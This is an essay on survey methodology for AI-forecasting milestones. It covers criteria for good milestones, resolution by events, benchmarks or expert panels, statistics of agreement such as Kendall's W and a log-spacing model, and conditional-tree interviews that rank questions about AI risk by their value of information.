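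Wide use needs its own milestone, for example "more than half of the research projects started in a year at the three AI companies that spend most on research are done this way". Comparing the forecast date for wide use with the date for the capability itself would show how long experts expect adoption to take. If one milestone covered both, a late date could mean that an expert doubts the technology or doubts that companies will trust it.

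### What a good milestone has to do

In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (Second Thoughts, 2023), Steve Newman, who writes about AI, proposed four tests for a milestone. It should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate. It should indicate real impact on the economy and society. It should measure what people want to know about, not an easier substitute. It should not allow what he calls degenerate solutions, which meet the milestone's wording but not its intent.

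*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers whose milestones were meant to be high-impact, easy to understand and plausibly resolvable. These aims mostly overlap with Newman's tests, but "easy to understand" is a useful addition. The second revision above is clearly defined but over 80 words long, and a respondent with ten of these to read may skim. A short version with the details underneath would be better.

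Skimming is a problem even with careful respondents. LEAP asked when AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The criteria count assistance as substantial only if a majority of five expert mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that it probably couldn't have been produced without AI. But LEAP found that panelists with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speedup, while those with low forecasts tended to be stricter. So the condition that decides the answer should be in the question itself.

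Zhang and colleagues also changed the definition of human-level AI used in a 2016 survey. The older definition required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The newer one required machines, taken together, to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The newer definition is easier to resolve in some ways, because machines can meet it even if they fail at one odd task, and because it specifies which human to compare them with. But it drops the condition on cost, so a system too expensive for any company to run would count.

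Newman's warning about substitutes draws on the history of AI. Researchers once used chess to test reasoning because it is easy to measure, but a search program with some rules of thumb could play it well. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but lacked much of what a lawyer needs, such as memory and the ability to stick to the facts. An exam is easy to mark because it gives candidates everything they need in one booklet, but this also makes it unlike the work it tests for.

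The obvious remedy is to use real work, but real work changes as AI improves. Newman considered measuring what share of the open requests on public software projects AI could handle. If AI can do 60% of them today, people will use it to do those, and soon only the other 40% will be left. AI will then be able to handle almost none of the open requests, although it is as capable as before. Newman calls milestones like this "self-polluting". A partial solution is to measure the share of *completed* requests that AI handled without help. This share rises as AI improves, but only after people have started using the AI.

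Newman thought only two milestones on his own list passed every test: doing very well in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is a surprising choice because it is an exam with a fixed set of problems, much like the bar exam he criticises. Newman had thought hard about the tests and found only one or two milestones that pass, so a survey team shouldn't expect all of its milestones to pass. When it reports the forecasts, it should say which tests each milestone fails.

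### The book that Racter wrote

A simple computer program called Racter reached the reasonable-sounding milestone "AI writes a published work of fiction" in 1984, when a publisher brought out its book *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. The book has 120 pages of short stories, poems and imagined conversations.

The book met the wording of the milestone without demonstrating the ability that anyone would have had in mind. Second Thoughts explains that people were interested in the book because a computer had written it, and hardly at all because of its contents. The milestone relied on publishers to judge quality, but this publisher had a different reason to publish the book.

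The same thing could happen with much more recent milestones. Zhang and colleagues asked when AI would write a novel that makes the New York Times bestseller list, and the combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2034. A novel could make the list because readers are curious about a book by an AI. AISI suggested AI-written papers in top journals, which has a similar weakness, since an editor might accept the first such paper partly because it is the first.

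Newman would exclude any result that people value only because AI produced it, and any that looks like a fluke. He would also give little weight to the first few successes and wait for several in different fields. A survey team can write such conditions into the resolution criteria, for example by hiding the author's identity from the judges or by requiring five successes instead of one.

A good way to find these problems is to ask how someone could meet the milestone with the least effort. For the research milestone above, a company could choose 20 easy questions, so the criteria should require an independent group to choose the questions before the test. The company could also choose questions that take three months only because they involve a lot of repetitive work. Newman gives the example of fixing every spelling mistake in the comments of a large program, which takes a long time but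 needs no planning. The interview guide's question about what might fool other people but not the expert serves the same purpose.

### Events, benchmarks and panels

Someone eventually has to decide whether AI has reached each milestone. They can check whether a particular event has happened, look at a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), or ask a panel of experts to judge.

An event is usually closest to what people care about. For example, LEAP asked what share of ride-hailing trips in the United States self-driving cars will provide, and companies' financial reports should settle the answer. But an event depends on more than AI. LEAP's Millennium Prize question requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, that someone has found a solution. Many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that the institute waits at least two years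 after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible. The criteria mention reports of a solution, not the award itself, so these panelists may have been forecasting the wrong thing. Either way, their forecasts depended partly on how fast the institute works.

A benchmark score is much easier to check, but the benchmark may change or go out of use before the forecast date. For a question about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Murphy and colleagues wrote rules for several ways this could happen:

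- If the benchmark's developer changes the problems, they will pay for a test on the original version.
- If nobody has published a score in the year before the deadline, perhaps because models already score above 90%, at least three outside experts will help decide.
- If a model has seen the problems in training and scores much higher as a result, they may adjust or reject the score.

Benchmark scores can also change substantially while a survey is open. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete 80% of the time on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR added a new model that reached 3.1 hours, about twice the best result when the survey opened. Most of the progress that the median expert expected for the year had happened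 while people were still answering. A team that uses a benchmark should record the best score at the time of each response.

For many important milestones there is no event or benchmark that would settle the matter, and the team has to rely on a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for AGI in the same survey. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it does. To count as AGI, a system has to be commercially available and meet two conditions:

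1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These years apply only if the panel agrees before 2100, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would misreport the result. Someone who gave these answers would see a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065, reaching 50% at some point between the two.

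Asking about a panel settles who decides, but it means respondents must forecast people's opinions of AI. If an expert expects a system to meet both conditions in 2035 but thinks half of the panel won't admit it until 2040, the expert should answer 2040. The answer also depends on who is on the panel. In an earlier question that the panel will settle by a vote in 2030, LEAP told respondents that 10% of its experts were economists, but economists made up 20% of the experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys. LEAP has sensibly promised to recruit a panel with the original mix if the membership changes significantly, but that promise would be hard to keep over 70 years.

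The panelists also need to apply the same definition. A footnote on the institute's page describes the AGI question as about a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder than beating the 90th percentile, as the full definition requires, so a panelist who remembered the footnote could still vote no years after one who checked the full definition had voted yes. The cost limits differ too. LEAP allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, but a capability in its 2030 scenarios can't cost more than a person. A system that costs three times as much as a person could therefore count as AGI without having any of the capabilities in the scenarios.

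If an event is available that doesn't depend too much on institutions, a team should use it. Otherwise, it should use a benchmark for milestones a few years away and a panel for the rest. It can also combine these methods, as LEAP did for the Millennium Prize question, where an event comes first and mathematicians then judge how much the AI contributed.

### A self-sufficient AI population

Another approach is to replace "AGI" with something easier to picture. Ajeya Cotra proposed this at the start of 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, after people argued about whether the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. She thought it wasn't, because it couldn't do things like run a profitable vending machine, but she didn't find the argument very interesting.

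Her milestone is a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz for chips, make the chips, build new data centres, and find new materials when the old ones ran out.

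Cotra argues that people interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in very different ways, and that describing the consequences of an extreme capability in detail is more reliable. This should work well in interviews, because an expert who thinks the milestone is far away can say which part they doubt, such as robots being able to maintain a chip factory, and the interviewer can ask about it. Detailed descriptions also reveal disagreements that the term "AGI" can hide. Cotra thinks that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, and she expects many people who say we already have AGI to find this absurd.

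The milestone deliberately includes deployment. If AI could run the power stations but people still did it, the AI population might not survive without people, and the milestone might not have been reached. Cotra sees this as an advantage because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains soon after AI makes it possible, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. A survey would still benefit from a second question about when AI *could* do all of this if people let it. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a forecast of 2050 came from doubts about robots or about how soon companies would automate.

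It is also impossible to test directly, since nobody can remove all the humans to see what happens. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, there are many robots, and people still do some jobs, but nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them. A survey would probably need a panel to decide, and the panel would be unsure too.

One objection to milestones like this is that they become less useful as they get closer. Everyone can see roughly what they mean while they are far off, but later people argue about whether AI has already reached them, as they now do with AGI. Another example is AI making half of all people permanently unemployable. When that happens, nobody will be able to tell whether those people are unemployable for good or just out of work.

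The usual reply is that precise milestones have their own problems. The forecast for "AI can replace 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely" may depend on the last few jobs, which people might keep for legal reasons or because clients want to deal with a person. Those jobs could delay the milestone by years without making much difference to the world. Someone who wants to know how long there is to prepare for dangerous AI would still have to work out how the date for remote jobs relates to the date when AI becomes dangerous.

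Vagueness matters less when the ambiguous period is short compared with the differences between forecasts. Suppose the period lasts three years. It hardly affects the results if experts' dates for the milestone run from 2030 to 2060, but if they run from 2028 to 2031, the experts could all expect the same events and differ only in when they would say the milestone had arrived. Vague milestones are therefore more acceptable for distant events, and the team can add more precise milestones that would come earlier. For Cotra's milestone, these could be a power station that runs for a year without anyone on site, and then a chip factory that does the same.

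### Cutting the list

By this point the team may have 40 draft milestones, which is too many. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes per question, including time to write their reasons. At that rate, 40 milestones would take more than five hours. Giving only dates takes less time, but few researchers would think carefully about 40 of them.

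The team can first remove milestones that AI has already reached and those that duplicate another. It can then remove any that a trick like Racter's could meet, if no change to the criteria would prevent it. If experts understand a milestone in opposite ways, the team has to reword it or, failing that, remove it. After the survey, LEAP had to discard a whole question about schools' use of AI because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways, despite extensive vetting.

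A milestone that is hard to resolve can still be worth keeping, because the most important ones are often the hardest to resolve. LEAP kept a question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of electricity or the wheel, and told respondents it would never resolve the question because the answer is too subjective. The team can do the same with one or two milestones, as long as it doesn't later use them to judge anyone's accuracy.

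The research team should not remove a milestone at this stage just because experts disagree about it, since the next round may show that the wording caused the disagreement. The team should also record which milestones it cuts and why, in case an expert suggests one of them again in the next round.

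## Measuring agreement on order and spacing

In the second round, each expert puts the draft milestones in order and gives the year by which they think each one has a 50% chance of being reached. If the years contradict the order, the interviewer asks why.

Here are invented answers from three experts, as waiting times in years:

| | A: AI finishes a week-long programming task | B: AI runs research projects | C: AI can replace a researcher | D: Robots build a data centre without human help |
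|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Expert 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Expert 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

### Order: Kendall's W

Kendall's W measures how alike several rankings are, from 0 to 1. Each expert's earliest milestone gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. The team adds up the ranks for each milestone. If the experts agree, the totals are far apart, because one milestone collects all the 1s and another all the highest ranks. If they order the milestones at random, the totals tend to be similar. With *m* experts and *n* milestones,

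W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared deviations of the rank totals from their mean. The largest possible S is m²(n³ − n)/12, which occurs when every expert gives the same order, so W is S as a share of its maximum.

Experts 1 and 2 rank the milestones 1, 2, 3, 4, and expert 3 ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. The milestones' rank totals are 3, 7, 8 and 12, with a mean of 7.5. S, the sum of squared deviations from that mean, is 20.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 41. The maximum is 9 × 60 / 12 = 45, so W = 41/45 = 0.91.

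Delphi researchers often report W with a label for the strength of agreement. *The life and health challenges of young Malaysian couples* calls 0.7 strong agreement and 0.9 unusually strong. On that scale, our three experts agree unusually strongly, even though they disagree about B and C. That disagreement has little effect on W because A and D contribute 40.5 of the 41 points in S. For B and C alone, W is 0.11, the lowest value possible with three experts and two milestones.

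So the team should also list, for every pair of milestones, the share of experts who put each one first. In the example, the experts all agree on five of the six pairs but split two to one on B and C, so the interviewer should look into that pair.

Experts often give the same year for two milestones. Both milestones then get the average of the ranks they would have taken, and the formula needs a correction. *Species Associations* (Legendre, 2005) gives the correction. For each group of *t* tied milestones in one expert's ranking, the team calculates t³ − t. It multiplies the sum of these values by *m* and subtracts the result from m²(n³ − n). If expert 3 had answered 6 years for both B and C, S would be 42.5 and W would be 510/522, or 0.98, compared with 0.94 without the correction.

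### Spacing: pace and position

W ignores the size of the gaps. Expert 1 could expect to wait 800 years for D instead of 8 and W would stay the same. A simple model deals with the gaps:

log t(i,j) = a(i) + s(j) + e(i,j)

Here t(i,j) is expert *i*'s waiting time for milestone *j*. The term a(i) is the expert's overall pace, with higher values for experts who expect everything to take longer. The term s(j) is the milestone's position relative to the others, which is the same for all experts. The remainder e(i,j) is what pace and position don't explain, and is small when experts agree on spacing.

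Taking logarithms turns ratios between waits into differences. In base 2, a difference of one unit means that one wait is twice as long as the other. If every expert has dated every milestone, the team can fit the model in a spreadsheet. An expert's pace is the average of their log waits, and a milestone's position is the average of its log waits minus the average of all the log waits.

In the example, the three paces correspond to typical waits of 2.8, 5.7 and 8.5 years. The positions of A, B, C and D are −1.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 1.5 doublings. The model places B and C almost together because it averages two opposite views, although none of the experts believes they are that close. The remainders for A and D are zero. For expert 3 they are +0.67 on B and −0.67 on C, so this expert expects a wait 59% longer than the model predicts for B and 37% shorter for C. The remainders of the other two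 experts are half as large. The team can use the remainders to decide whom to call and what to ask about.

Like Ana and Ben, experts 1 and 2 agree on ratios but not on gaps in years. An expert who answered 8, 9, 11 and 15 years would instead have the same gaps as expert 1 but very different ratios. That expert would expect progress to take longer to reach A and then continue at the speed expert 1 expects, whereas expert 2 expects it to be half as fast throughout. The team can fit the model with and without the logarithm to see which version predicts the waits better.

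Working with ratios has some practical drawbacks:

- **Rounding matters a lot for near milestones.** If the survey takes place at the end of 2026, "2027" could mean a wait of one month or twelve. The team should ask for months when the wait is under about three years.
- **A milestone that an expert thinks has already arrived has no waiting time to take a logarithm of.** The team should leave out that answer and find out what the expert counted.
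- **The ratios depend on the starting date.** Suppose a year passes and experts 1 and 2 keep their forecasts. Expert 1 now has 1, 3 and 7 years to wait for B, C and D, and expert 2 has 3, 7 and 15. Expert 1 expects C to take 3 times as long as B, and expert 2 expects 2.3 times. Their ratios no longer match, though neither has changed their mind. A team whose rounds are months apart should keep counting from the original date.

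### Calling expert 3

The interviewer asks expert 3 what B and C mean. Expert 3 took B, "AI runs research projects", to describe what companies routinely do, and C, "AI can replace a researcher", to mean that somebody has shown it in a laboratory. The other two experts had pictured a demonstration for B and wide use for C.

The team rewords B as "in a published test, AI completes a research project without help" and C as "AI runs most of the research projects at the largest AI companies". Experts 1 and 2 keep their answers. Expert 3 now answers 3, 6, 12 and 24 years. W rises to 1, every remainder falls to zero, and the positions become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

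The forecasts for D still range from 8 to 24 years. The rewording could not narrow that range, because the experts disagree about how fast AI will progress.

### How social scientists test an ordered list

The sociologist Louis Guttman dealt with a similar problem in attitude surveys. In a classic example, researchers ask people which forms of social contact with immigrants they would accept, from living in the same country to marriage into the family. On a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who accepts a closer form of contact also accepts all the more distant ones, so the number of times a person says yes is enough to reconstruct all their answers.

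A team can test milestones in the same way by picking a year and checking which ones each expert expects by then. Seven years out, expert 1 expects A, B and C, and expert 2 expects A and B. Before the rewording, expert 3 expects A and C but not B, which breaks the pattern. Changing one of the 12 answers would repair it, so the scale reproduces 11 of 12, or 92%. Researchers commonly treat 90% as good enough, but that would be too lenient here. Checking only one year can also miss the problem, so the team should try several. Five years out, for example, expert 3 expects only A, and the pattern looks perfect.

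Later methods relax Guttman's strict rule. Mokken scaling allows for answers that break the pattern by chance. The Rasch model, common in educational testing, also estimates how far apart the items are by splitting each answer into a part due to the person and a part due to the item. The spacing model similarly splits each answer into pace and position.

### The AGI-09 survey

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, report that the 21 AGI-09 attendees "strongly disagree" about the order of key milestones as well as their timing. It is hard to guess this from the medians:

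| Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|
| Passing third grade | 2030 |
| Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 |
| Superhuman AI | 2045 |

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the first three dates, each for a 50% chance, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the date for superhuman AI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a magazine summary by Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel of their own results, notes that only superhuman AI had an agreed place in the order, either last or tied with another milestone. Listing the four dates together can make the path from child to genius look more agreed than it was.

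Some of the reasons the experts gave were about AI. One expert thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test because a machine taking the test would have to hide its superior abilities. Another thought a machine taking the test would need everything a Nobel-level AI needs and would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion.

Other reasons depend on how respondents interpret the milestone. One expert pointed out that better language processing might get an AI through a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a third-grader. A respondent who placed the Turing test late explained why in a blog post with the same title as the magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). He had always assumed that the judges would know enough about psychiatry, the brain and AI to expose a less-than-human machine quickly. Anyone who imagined a chat with an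 ordinary stranger was predicting the date of a much easier test.

The survey team knew the term was ambiguous. According to AI Impacts, some participants asked about it, and the team encouraged them to think of a one-hour test because chatbots might game a five-minute one. This specified the test's length but not its judges. One participant also seems to have taken "best guess" to mean something other than the year with a 50% chance, so a survey should explicitly ask for the year with a 50% chance.

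Goertzel and colleagues took the variety of orders as a sign that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI could reach the milestones in several sequences. They may be right, but a second interview with the people who disagreed would have helped rule out the possibility that those people had simply understood the milestones differently.

### Milestones that must come in order

The agreement about superhuman AI follows almost entirely from its definition, but it still raises W. Suppose 21 experts all put superhuman AI last and order the other three milestones at random. Their W would average 0.62. *Factors that favor or hinder the acquisition of a digital culture*, a Delphi study of large organisations in Chile, uses a scale on which this is "good agreement" (0.5 to 0.7). If the team left out superhuman AI, W would average 0.05.

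Lists drawn from interviews contain many pairs in which one milestone can't come before the other. For example, AI can't complete month-long tasks reliably without being able to complete week-long ones, and companies can't widely use an ability that AI doesn't have. The team should mark every pair in which one milestone contains or requires the other, and calculate agreement only on pairs that could happen in either order.

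The worked example has this problem after the rewording. AI almost certainly won't run most research projects at the largest companies before it can complete one in a test, so nobody could now sensibly put C before B. The rise in W from 0.91 to 1 is therefore weak evidence that the experts now understand each other. The matching ratios are better evidence, since the definitions don't require wide use to take twice as long as the demonstration.

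### Agreement by chance

A few experts can agree without sharing any view of the future. Legendre gives a formula that connects W to the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If *r* is the average correlation over all pairs of experts, then

W = ((m − 1)r + 1) / m

When the experts' orders are unrelated, *r* averages zero and W averages 1/m, which is 0.5 for two experts, 0.33 for three and 0.04 for 24. Two people who answered at random would, on average, reach what the Malaysian study calls moderate agreement. A team that interviewed 6 people in one round and 20 in the next should therefore use *r* rather than W to compare the rounds. In the worked example, *r* was 0.87 before the rewording.

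For small groups, the team can count how often random orderings would produce a high W. Three experts who order four milestones at random will all give the same order once in 576 times, and will reach a W of 0.91 or more 1.7% of the time. Two experts who order three milestones at random will agree completely one time in six. A team that tries several drafts on a handful of people and keeps the one with the highest W is even more likely to get a high value by chance.

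For larger groups, Legendre recommends a permutation test. A computer shuffles each expert's ranking separately, calculates W, and repeats this thousands of times. The *p*-value is the share of W values, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. In simulations, Legendre found that the usual chi-squared shortcut was too cautious when there were few judges. The chi-squared test is also less reliable with few items, and *Developing a readiness evaluation framework for public hospital-led digital home nursing services* did not use it for a list of only five.

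A low *p*-value means that at least some of the rankings are probably related, but they may still agree very little. With enough experts and items, even a slight shared tendency will produce a low *p*-value. *A Delphi method on the positive impact of COVID-19 on higher education* treats a significant W as a sign of consensus and adds that a low W automatically comes with a high *p*-value. But *Development of health emergency response capability evaluation framework for primary health institutions* reports W values between 0.16 and 0.20 with *p* below 0.001. It calls the coordination among its experts "satisfactory", although their rankings had little in common.

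The test can also give a significant result when one judge disagrees with the rest. Legendre's example treats four mite species as judges and ranks ten sites by each species' abundance. W was 0.44, which was significant at the 5% level, yet one species' correlations with the other three averaged −0.17. A survey team should calculate each expert's average correlation with the others and interview anyone whose average is unusually low.

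W can also be low when experts agree. In *An external peer review instrument for Korean Medicine clinical practice guideline drafts*, nearly every item got a top rating, so there were almost no differences for W to measure. The same would happen with milestones that all the experts expect within the same few months, because they would put them in many different orders without caring much about the order. Letting experts mark milestones as tied avoids this.

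### Medians that mislead

The median gap between two milestones is not the gap between their medians. In the first set of answers in the worked example, the median wait is 6 years for C and 16 years for D, a gap of 10 years. But the experts' own gaps are 4, 8 and 18 years, with a median of 8. Medians can even reverse the order:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Expert 2 | 10 | 9 |
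| Expert 3 | 12 | 11 |
| Median | 10 | 11 |

Two of the three experts expect Y first, but the medians put X first. The team should calculate the gap or ratio for each expert before taking a median. A report that lists median dates should not present them as the order experts expect.

Dates also don't show how sure an expert is about the order. Someone who answers 2034 for one milestone and 2036 for another might think either is almost equally likely to come first, or might be certain of the order and unsure only about the timing. Interviewers can distinguish these cases by asking how likely one milestone is to come before the other. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that experts gave a median probability of 27.5% to digital minds, computers that can fare well or badly, arriving before AGI. Participants also offered many plausible arguments for digital minds coming first. A ranking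 would not distinguish an expert who gives 27.5% from one who gives 1%, because both would put AGI first.

### What to do with "never"

Some experts will say that a milestone will never arrive, so the team needs to decide how to count "never" before it sees the answers. A second blog post that shares the title of the AGI-09 article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), counts nine of the 21 respondents as answering "never" for superhuman AI and 11 as expecting it by the 2040s. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median is the eleventh answer, which falls in the 2040s or earlier. If the team drops the nine, the median of the 12 remaining answers could be much earlier. If two more of the 21 had said "never", there would be no median year.

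Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a 90% chance of machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 170 respondents, 28 ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out when they calculated the median of 2075. If they had counted them as later than any date, the median would have been later than about 60% of the dated answers.

For medians and rankings, the fairest rule is to treat "never" as later than every date and to count two "nevers" from one expert as a tie. The spacing model can't use "never" because it has no logarithm, and replacing it with a distant year such as 2500 would let an arbitrary choice determine the spacing. It is better to leave "never" out of the model and report how many experts gave that answer.

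The interviewer should also ask respondents why they placed each milestone where they did. The respondent who placed the Turing test late saw no compelling reason to spend money on making a machine imitate human weaknesses. An expert with that view might say "never" about something they consider possible, because they doubt people will want to build it. The team could ask separately whether a milestone is possible and whether people will want to build it.

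### Dropping the milestones people dispute

Cutting disputed milestones also raises W. In the Chilean study, W was 0.51 for the factors on which the 23 experts had reached consensus and 0.42 for the rest. Reporting W for only the agreed factors would have made the panel look more united.

In the worked example, deleting B before anyone called expert 3 would have raised W from 0.91 to 1. Expert 3 would still have thought that C meant a laboratory demonstration, and the survey would have gone out with that ambiguity. The spacing model would still have revealed the problem, because experts 1 and 2 expect C to take four times as long as A, but expert 3 expects it to take only twice as long.

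The team should therefore report agreement on both the full list and the final one, and say which milestones it removed. Disputed milestones may be the most worth keeping, depending on the survey's purpose.

### Checking with experts who took no part

Adding new people to every round helps detect agreement that comes only from learning the team's vocabulary. A stricter test uses experts who have never spoken to the team and see only the written milestones. The team should set this group aside before the first round, matching the interviewees' mix of builders, sceptics and forecasters but avoiding their close colleagues.

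The team can first compare the average correlation *r* among the newcomers with *r* among the interviewees. It can also use the positions from the interviews to predict the newcomers' answers. Suppose a newcomer answers 2, 5, 9 and 20 years for A, B, C and D. This expert's typical wait of 6.5 years, combined with the positions found after the rewording, gives predicted waits of 2.3, 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 years. All four answers are within 15% of the predictions, so this newcomer seems to space the milestones as the interviewees do. The team must fix the positions before it looks at the new answers, so that those answers don't influence the model they are meant to test.

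Neither comparison shows that the redrafting helped, since newcomers might have agreed just as well on the first draft. To test whether it helped, the team can randomly assign half of the newcomers to the first draft and half to the final one. It should compare the two groups' agreement only on milestones that appear in both drafts, and only on pairs of milestones whose definitions don't already determine their order. With ten people in each group, only a large difference will be distinguishable from chance.

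The team can use a group of newcomers as a test only once. If the team rewords a milestone because of their answers, those newcomers have helped draft it, so the team needs a new group to test the new wording.

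## Choosing milestones for agreement or for information

After measuring agreement, a team still has to choose which milestones to include in the survey. It can choose the ones that experts put in the same order or the ones whose arrival would most change experts' minds about some larger question, but these are often different milestones.

Suppose Ben expects longer waits than Ana because he thinks researchers will run short of chips for their experiments, while Ana thinks AI will find ways to need fewer chips. A milestone such as "a new training method cuts the computing needed for a leading AI model by 90%" would help show which of them is right. But it could come before or after any of the three milestones Ana and Ben dated, or never happen, so it has no fixed place in their sequence.

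### The case for each aim

Milestones in an agreed order are easier to use, because they give experts a common scale and respondents only have to date them. The team can repeat the questions every year and see whether the forecasts change. An early milestone can also help forecasters update their dates for later ones, but they learn little from it if everyone is already sure when it will arrive.

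The case for informative milestones is that readers often care about something other than dates. Ana and Ben could agree on every date and still disagree about whether automated research would be dangerous. A government deciding whether to restrict such research would want to know what each would count as a warning sign, and how likely they think that sign is to appear. If they name their warning signs in advance, they will also find it harder to explain them away later.

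Warning signs rarely make a good sequence. Many will probably never happen, so they have no median date, and there is often no reason to expect one before another.

### The conditional trees interviews

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is a detailed attempt to find informative questions about AI. The researchers started from what they call an ultimate question: whether AI will cause human extinction (a fall to fewer than 5,000 people) by 2100. They then interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find earlier events that would change people's answers.

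The experts came through the institute's funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk above 10%. The three superforecasters all put it below 10%, and the team included them to get some less worried views. The interviews took about an hour:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | The interviewer explains conditional trees with a diagram and mentions a $1,000 prize for interviews that lead to the best questions |
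| 5–10 minutes | The interviewee estimates the probability of extinction and names the main forces that could change it |
| 15–20 minutes | The interviewee finds an event that could happen by the first date and would change the estimate a lot |
| 10–15 minutes each | The interviewee does the same for a second and a third date |
| 5 minutes | The interviewer asks who has influenced the interviewee, and whom they respect but disagree with |

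For each date, the interviewee first brainstorms events they consider at least 10% likely. The interviewer reads the list back, and the interviewee picks the best event or combines several with "and" or "or". The interviewee then adds detail and gives a new probability of extinction, assuming the event happens.

The appendix that sets out this protocol also lists what went wrong. The default dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070 didn't suit interviewees who expected fast progress, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own dates. The interviewers often ran out of time. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events despite the 10% rule. Some interviewees, mostly older professors, wouldn't follow the format, and their answers were hard to turn into questions. The interviewers also regretted not asking how likely the chosen event was, and added this question to the published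 script. A milestone team could save 10 to 15 minutes by dropping the third date.

A separate group of question writers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions. They drafted several versions of each idea, looked for ways each version could give the wrong answer, and changed thresholds that made the answer almost certain. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems will stop many people from voting, travelling, using their money, going online, or getting certain housing or jobs. Each of these has its own threshold, such as 5% of voting-age citizens being unable to vote in a national election.

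### Value of information

*Value of information* is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change a forecast on another. Suppose that a forecaster gives an outcome a 10% chance and a milestone a 30% chance, and would raise the outcome to 20% if the milestone occurred. These three numbers determine what the forecaster should think if it doesn't occur, because the 10% has to be the weighted average of the two cases:

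0.10 = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × *x*

So *x* is 0.04/0.70, or about 5.7%. The forecast has a 30% chance of rising by 10 percentage points and a 70% chance of falling by 4.3. These changes average zero, as they should, because a forecaster who expects to raise a forecast should already have raised it. If we ignore the direction, the expected change is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.3 = 6 percentage points.

McCaslin and colleagues use a different measure of change, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a forecast that moves from *p* to *q*, it is

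D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the example, D is 0.0444 if the milestone occurs and 0.0119 if it doesn't. The value of information is the weighted average of the two, 0.3 × 0.0444 + 0.7 × 0.0119, or about 0.0216.

That number is hard to interpret, so the study divides it by the value of being told the outcome itself, which is the most the forecaster could learn. This maximum is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), or 0.325 when *p* is 10%. The milestone scores 0.0216/0.325, or 6.7% of the maximum, so the forecaster expects it to remove 6.7% of their uncertainty about the outcome. By comparison, when the study's superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, no question averaged more than 6.34%.

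The percentage score and the expected change in percentage points can rank milestones very differently. One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance and the event in the voting and travel question a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the extinction forecast to 10% if that event happened. The expected change is only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 6 in the example above, but the question scored 25% of the maximum because half of this person's probability of extinction came from worlds in which the event had happened. A team should report both numbers, since a reader interested in large changes in risk may not care about a forecast that moves between 0.05% and 0.1%.

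Conditional forecasts are also difficult to make. Someone who gives the outcome a 10% chance and the milestone a 30% chance would contradict themselves by giving the outcome more than about 33% if the milestone occurs, because 30% of 33% is already about 10%. The superforecasters and experts often made this mistake at first, and the survey asked them to revise their forecasts. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that people can use such inconsistencies to work out what they believe. In its example, a person starts at 10%, thinks through what they would believe with and without some event, and finds that their answers imply 13%.

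### Nine times as informative

Eight superforecasters rated the questions. They spent about a minute on each of the 75, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. The study compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular questions about AI from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Here are some of the average scores:

| Question | Source | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
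| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of it happening again | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
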